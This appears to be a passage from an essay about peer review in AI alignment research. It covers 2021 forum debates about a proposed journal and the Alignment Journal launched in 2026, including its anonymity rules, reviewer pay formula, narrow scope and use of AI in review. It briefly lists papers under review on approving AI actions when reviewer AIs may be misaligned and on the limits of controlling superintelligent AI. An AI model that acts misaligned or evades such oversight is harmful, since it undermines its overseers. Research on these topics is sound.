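The team member had named Rohin among the people who talked about the need for more review, and Rohin replied that his view was mixed. He often found alignment work conceptually confused or poorly argued. He wrote that reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which he didn't expect. He also predicted that reviewers would repeat old arguments about whether the work was worth doing, when he usually wanted them to discuss the details. He thought comments on the two forums rarely discussed details well, and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine learning paper. Buck, another researcher named in the post, shared his doubt about the reviewers.

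Someone replied that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the authors, not fewer. Rohin accepted the correction but still didn't expect reviewers to catch problems. The review of Kokotajlo's post supports both views. The reviewers misread a central claim and hadn't fully read the report behind it, as Rohin would have predicted, but the discussion they started exposed a missing step.

Another participant argued that Rohin and Buck presumably reasoned better than the authors who frustrated them, so they could write good reviews themselves. Rohin said he already gave feedback to authors whose work he was more optimistic about, usually in private and usually on papers. Making it public would take him perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and meet a higher standard. This is a serious problem for Shimi's hope that a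 journal could make public the kind of criticism researchers exchanged in Google Docs. Even if the estimate is several times too high, a researcher who comments on ten private drafts might manage only a few public reviews in the same time.

In the same thread, Seb Farquhar was considering a well-funded "journal" that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within about a week and return first reviews within about two weeks. He thought existing venues were slow and had few reviewers who knew alignment. He also doubted that researchers sought enough criticism on their own, since comments from people who think differently are uncomfortable. Another commenter preferred to put the money into LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, because a separate journal would divide readers' attention. Someone else had talked to a few people who had ideas for a journal or conference, but none of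 these happened, mostly because those people were busy with other things.

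## The Alignment Journal of 2026 and the 2021 arguments

### From announcement to open submissions

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay finally started a journal, separate from Shimi's JAA. Riedel had earlier counted the field's papers with Deibel, and MacKinlay was a former research scientist at Data61, an Australian national laboratory. They announced the Alignment Journal in early 2026 in *An alignment journal coming soon*. At first they invited selected authors to submit. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit.

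Shimi had hoped that someone else would build the website and do the administration. At the Alignment Journal, software lead Yonatan Cale runs the submission system, and head of operations Kristi Uustalu handles communications, scheduling and finances. Riedel and MacKinlay are managing editors, and eight senior editors decide what to publish. The journal got its first year of funding from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added more, and NTT Research, where Riedel is a senior research scientist, provides in-kind support. A non-profit called Principles of Intelligence is the journal's legal parent until it can become independent.

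On the day the Alignment Journal opened, its home page listed four papers under review and none published. One gives conditions under which a panel of AI reviewers, any of which may be misaligned, can safely approve another AI's actions. Another extends a theorem that any sufficiently general and capable agent must contain a model of its environment. The third is about when optimising an imperfect stand-in for human values ends in catastrophe, and the fourth is a survey of the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total but had only three, and two of the papers had none.

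Riedel and MacKinlay's "ambitious goal" was to publish papers about a month after submission, though they expected to be slower at first. They promised to publish turnaround times, but no figures are known yet.

### How the rules differ from Shimi's

The founders preferred a journal to a conference for much the same reasons as Shimi. They also wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, whereas a conference tends to draw its reviewers from the people who submit papers. The table compares Shimi's plan with the rules the founders published in 2026, some of which are still provisional.

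| | JAA, as proposed in 2021 | Alignment Journal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Journal, submissions all year | Journal, submissions all year |
| Reviewers' names | Visible throughout | Hidden during review, public by default on acceptance |
| Published from the review | The reviews, next to accepted papers | A review summary |
| Scope | Many kinds of alignment research | Mainly theoretical and conceptual work |
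| Usefulness to alignment | Authors explain it | Editors and reviewers ask whether some alignment researchers should read the paper now |
| Possible harms | Authors submit a document on information hazards | Ethics review for demonstrable, immediate harms |
| Earlier conference papers | Extended versions welcome | Extended versions need substantial new results or insights |
| Reviewers' pay | None proposed | Payment, with a bonus for speed |

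Shimi argued that nobody could stay anonymous in such a small field. The Alignment Journal's founders agree about authors, because preprints and language models make it easy to work out who wrote a paper. They still hide reviewers' names during review so that people can be honest and junior researchers needn't fear reprisals. If the journal accepts a paper, it names the reviewers unless an editor grants an exception. If it rejects the paper, the reviewers stay anonymous, though the authors may make the conversation public.

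Anonymity protects reviewers who want to reject a paper by a friend or a famous researcher. Shimi's plan didn't offer this protection. It is incomplete, since the founders admit that an author could use a language model to guess who wrote a review. They also admit that a reviewer could unfairly block a good paper without ever being held accountable.

The second big difference is the review summary, which the founders first called a "reviewer abstract". One reviewer writes it at the end, drawing on the whole discussion, to help readers decide whether the paper is worth their time. The founders think the full exchange makes poor reading because it wanders and includes disagreements that the participants later settle. Readers of the 2021 thread about Kokotajlo's post would probably agree. A summary written after that discussion could have left out the misreading and kept the criticism that held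 up.

The summaries can be franker than the abstracts most authors would write for their own papers. In 2025, Daniel Herrmann summarized a paper by Abram Demski on when a decision theory would choose to keep itself unmodified. Herrmann explained the two main results, then warned that the formalism was dense, that the theorems needed strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic". He also said who would benefit from reading the paper carefully.

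Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but if they object to something in it and can't get the reviewers or editors to change it, they can withdraw the paper. An editor who has spent weeks on a paper will want to avoid that, so the negotiation may soften some criticism. Readers won't see what changed, whereas Shimi would have let them read the reviews themselves.

The journal is also less strict about harm than Shimi was. It requires a public preprint, so anyone can download a paper before an editor sees it. An ethics review can stop the journal from drawing attention to something dangerous, but it can't keep the information secret. In practice, authors must deal with information hazards before they submit, as Shimi said they should, but they don't have to write the document he wanted.

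Shimi's answer to Daniel about careers was that authors could publish at a conference first and then send the JAA an extended version. The Alignment Journal's rule on conference papers weakens this answer. The journal accepts an extended version only if it goes well beyond the conference paper, and its editors say that adding omitted proofs isn't enough. Those proofs are often what a theorist would add in a longer version.

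### What reviewers earn

The founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. Their draft formula starts with $100 plus $20 a page, not counting appendices, and doubles this for an excellent review. The reviewer gets another $100 for each week the review arrives ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the summary.

The base payment for reviewing a 20-page paper is $500. A standard review that arrives a week early earns $600. An excellent review that arrives two weeks early earns $1,000 plus $200 for being early, and the summary brings the total to $1,500. On long papers the formula rewards quality much more than speed. On a ten-page paper, however, an excellent review adds $300, the same as the bonus for sending any acceptable review three weeks early.

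The founders think spending an average of about $3,000 to review a paper is reasonable, because a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At that rate, reviewing all 82 papers that Riedel and Deibel listed for 2020 would cost about $246,000. A journal funded by donations could raise that much, but would have to do so every year.

Payment gives busy researchers a reason to review, which Shimi's plan and the token scheme lacked. The founders list several new problems it creates. People who would have reviewed out of goodwill may come to see it as badly paid work. Reviewers may argue with editors about what counts as excellent, and editors may favour their friends. Many government researchers and foreign graduate students on education visas can't take the money. The journal plans to let them direct it to a charity, but the founders admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

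In 2025 they had tried a simpler scheme, *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a conference journal meant to connect the Alignment Forum with academia (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025). Its first issue had nine workshop papers, and its second accompanied ODYSSEY, a conference in Berkeley in August 2025. Its reviewers were to get $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for the summary. A paper cost about $850, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, plus one summary.

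The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the summaries, but there was very little conflict. The first reports came in promptly, but after the conference reviewers were slow to answer the authors' responses. The organisers thought tying payment to the whole conversation might help, but they couldn't separate the effect of money from that of the conference deadline. When they described the trial, they hadn't yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought of the scheme. The trial is decent evidence that summaries work but weak evidence that payment does, and a journal that takes submissions all year won't have a conference deadline to speed up reviews.

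### Ryan's conditions, almost six years on

The Alignment Journal opened well after the period when Ryan had expected the case for a journal to improve, so the conditions he gave Shimi may now hold.

He wanted the field to produce several times as many papers a year as causal inference did in 2021. It may well do so now, but nobody has shown it, and no count of both fields seems to exist. There are signs of growth. The conference proceedings of AAAI (2025) include a 586-page track on AI alignment, and submissions to AIES (2025), a conference on AI and ethics, rose from 278 in 2021 to 748 in 2025. But AIES also covers law, philosophy and social science, and neither figure compares alignment with causal inference.

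Ryan also wanted about six tenured professors as editors, half of them at top-10 schools. The board partly meets these criteria. Benjamin Van Roy is a professor at Stanford and leads a team at Google DeepMind. Andrew Saxe is a professor at University College London, Dylan Hadfield-Menell is an associate professor at MIT, and Tim Rudner is an assistant professor at Toronto. Daniel Murfet left a permanent post in mathematics at Melbourne for Timaeus, an alignment research group, and Vanessa Kosoy works at independent research organisations. The other two members are Jan Kulveit and the philosopher Seth Lazar.

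This is a respectable board, but it has fewer senior professors from top-10 schools than Ryan asked for. The advisory board looks more impressive. It includes the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Vince Conitzer, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI. But Ryan had asked for editors, and advisers don't normally handle papers. Their names might still reassure a hiring committee.

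The founders most need his third condition to hold, that there is a steady supply of great papers that other top journals won't take. They chose foundational research because people commonly report that conferences serve it badly. They think machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities, and that traditional journals often don't know the alignment literature. But they don't say how many good papers were turned away. The nine papers in the first ILIAD issue and the four under review in October don't show this either, since their authors may not have tried anywhere else. A better test will be how many strong papers the journal publishes in its first couple of years, and whether their authors had trouble placing them elsewhere.

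The last condition was a real chance that another group would start a worse journal. No one can check that probability afterwards, but the main competition so far has come from an established conference rather than a worse journal. AAAI (2026), which Ryan considered prestigious enough in 2021, again had a special track on alignment. That fits his prediction that established venues would become friendlier to safety work, and it weakens the case for a new journal for papers that would suit AAAI just as well.

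The evidence only partly supports Ryan's conditions, and the two that depend on the number of papers have not been tested. But the founders have reduced one of the risks behind those conditions by recruiting well-known people before opening.

### A narrow scope

The journal's scope is much narrower than the one Shimi had in mind. A submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. It could present a theorem, a protocol with an analysed guarantee, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Editors will usually reject benchmark papers, model evaluations without a theoretical advance, and interpretability work that reports findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They also reject research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

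This suits the papers people worried about in 2021. *Logical Induction* would clearly qualify, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* probably would too. So would a theoretical paper on AI safety via debate, which Ryan had said was hard to publish. Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, who both worked on debate, are now advisers to the journal. But the journal can't give readers the overview of alignment research that Shimi hoped for if it turns away most empirical work. It also won't review a Forum post until the author has put it on a preprint server, so people like Davidmanheim and Rice would still have to spend time turning posts into papers.

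Several readers questioned the scope when the founders announced the journal. One asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, arguing that the most important questions in alignment are philosophical. A team member answered that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal, but that there was no point in starting one that excluded the work that mattered. The scope announced later includes moral philosophy, although a paper whose author is still unsure what it claims would have little chance. Another reader thought the name was wrong because much theoretical safety research isn't about giving AI systems the right values. Part of that reader's own research was about which systems would be safe whatever their values.

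A third reader asked about replications of empirical work. The team had no plans to publish them yet, partly because they wanted to start with a narrow, theoretical scope. They have since invited refutations of published results, counterexamples and failed attempts at formalisation. This is unusual, and it is useful because a researcher who spends months finding out that an approach doesn't work often has nowhere good to publish the result.

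Starting with a narrow scope is sensible. The team argued that they could review a field well only if they had a good editor in it, and a new journal that accepts weak papers in unfamiliar areas would quickly confirm what people feared about the JAA. The danger is that the scope stays narrow because the editors keep recruiting people like themselves.

Riedel and MacKinlay wrote that the project could fail. It might become a "status-chasing bottleneck", make good research harder to find, waste people's time, or interfere with other projects through poor coordination. They promised to publish figures on reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community responded positively and the editors still thought the journal was doing good. Accepted papers would stay online even if the journal closed, but its failure could make a second attempt harder.

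### AI-written papers and the supply of reviewers

In 2021 Shimi could assume that a small field would produce a manageable number of papers. That assumption is much less safe now that AI makes papers so easy to write. Jessica (2026) reported in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that ACL, a leading venue for language research, received more than 17,000 papers in its latest submission cycle, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. The journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days and now receives as many in 19. It has decided to limit how many papers each author can submit.

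Jessica described a feedback loop that can develop: overworked reviewers make more mistakes, so careless papers have a better chance of getting through, and people submit more of them. Paying reviewers doesn't solve the problem, because the Alignment Journal would run out of money if it sent them every submission. It has to reject bad papers before review.

For now the editors expect to do this by hand. The Alignment Journal is also developing an AI system that finds errors an editor can quickly check. If it proves accurate, the journal might automatically return flawed papers to their authors, who could resubmit after addressing the criticism. Authors and reviewers may use AI freely but remain responsible for what they write, and reviewers must say whether they used it. The journal may also buy specialised AI reports, at about $30 each, and show them to reviewers who have already written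 their own.

There is good evidence that AI can help with part of the work of reviewing. For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI review for less than $1 a paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, most of all for finding technical errors. Almost half of the reviewers said the AI had caught something humans would struggle to catch, and almost half said it had missed something they would have caught. Only 13.8 percent said the AI review changed their evaluation. The most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

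The models have improved since then, so these results probably understate what AI reviewers can do now. But if the complaint still holds, it matters a lot for this journal, which asks reviewers to decide whether a paper brings real insight and whether it is the most valuable thing for some researcher to read now. AI could check a proof and leave the reviewer more time for those questions, but the reviewer would still have to answer them.

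A reader of the original announcement suggested that authors pay a deposit that they would lose if reviewers rejected the paper as worthless. One of the team liked the idea but thought it would alarm university administrators. A deposit would also be awkward for a journal that intends to charge no fees. Someone else pointed out that *Quantum*, a physics journal about ten years old, waives its publication fees for anyone who asks but hasn't been overrun with bad papers, apparently because its editors reject them early.

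The number of reviewers can grow along with the number of papers. AIES expanded its programme committee from 93 people in 2021 to 690 in 2025, which reduced submissions per member from about three to about one. But AIES could draw on several large academic fields, while the Alignment Journal needs people who can follow a difficult argument about agents or decision theory. The journal hopes to find more of them by using language models to search neighbouring disciplines, and it lets researchers volunteer to review papers listed on its website.
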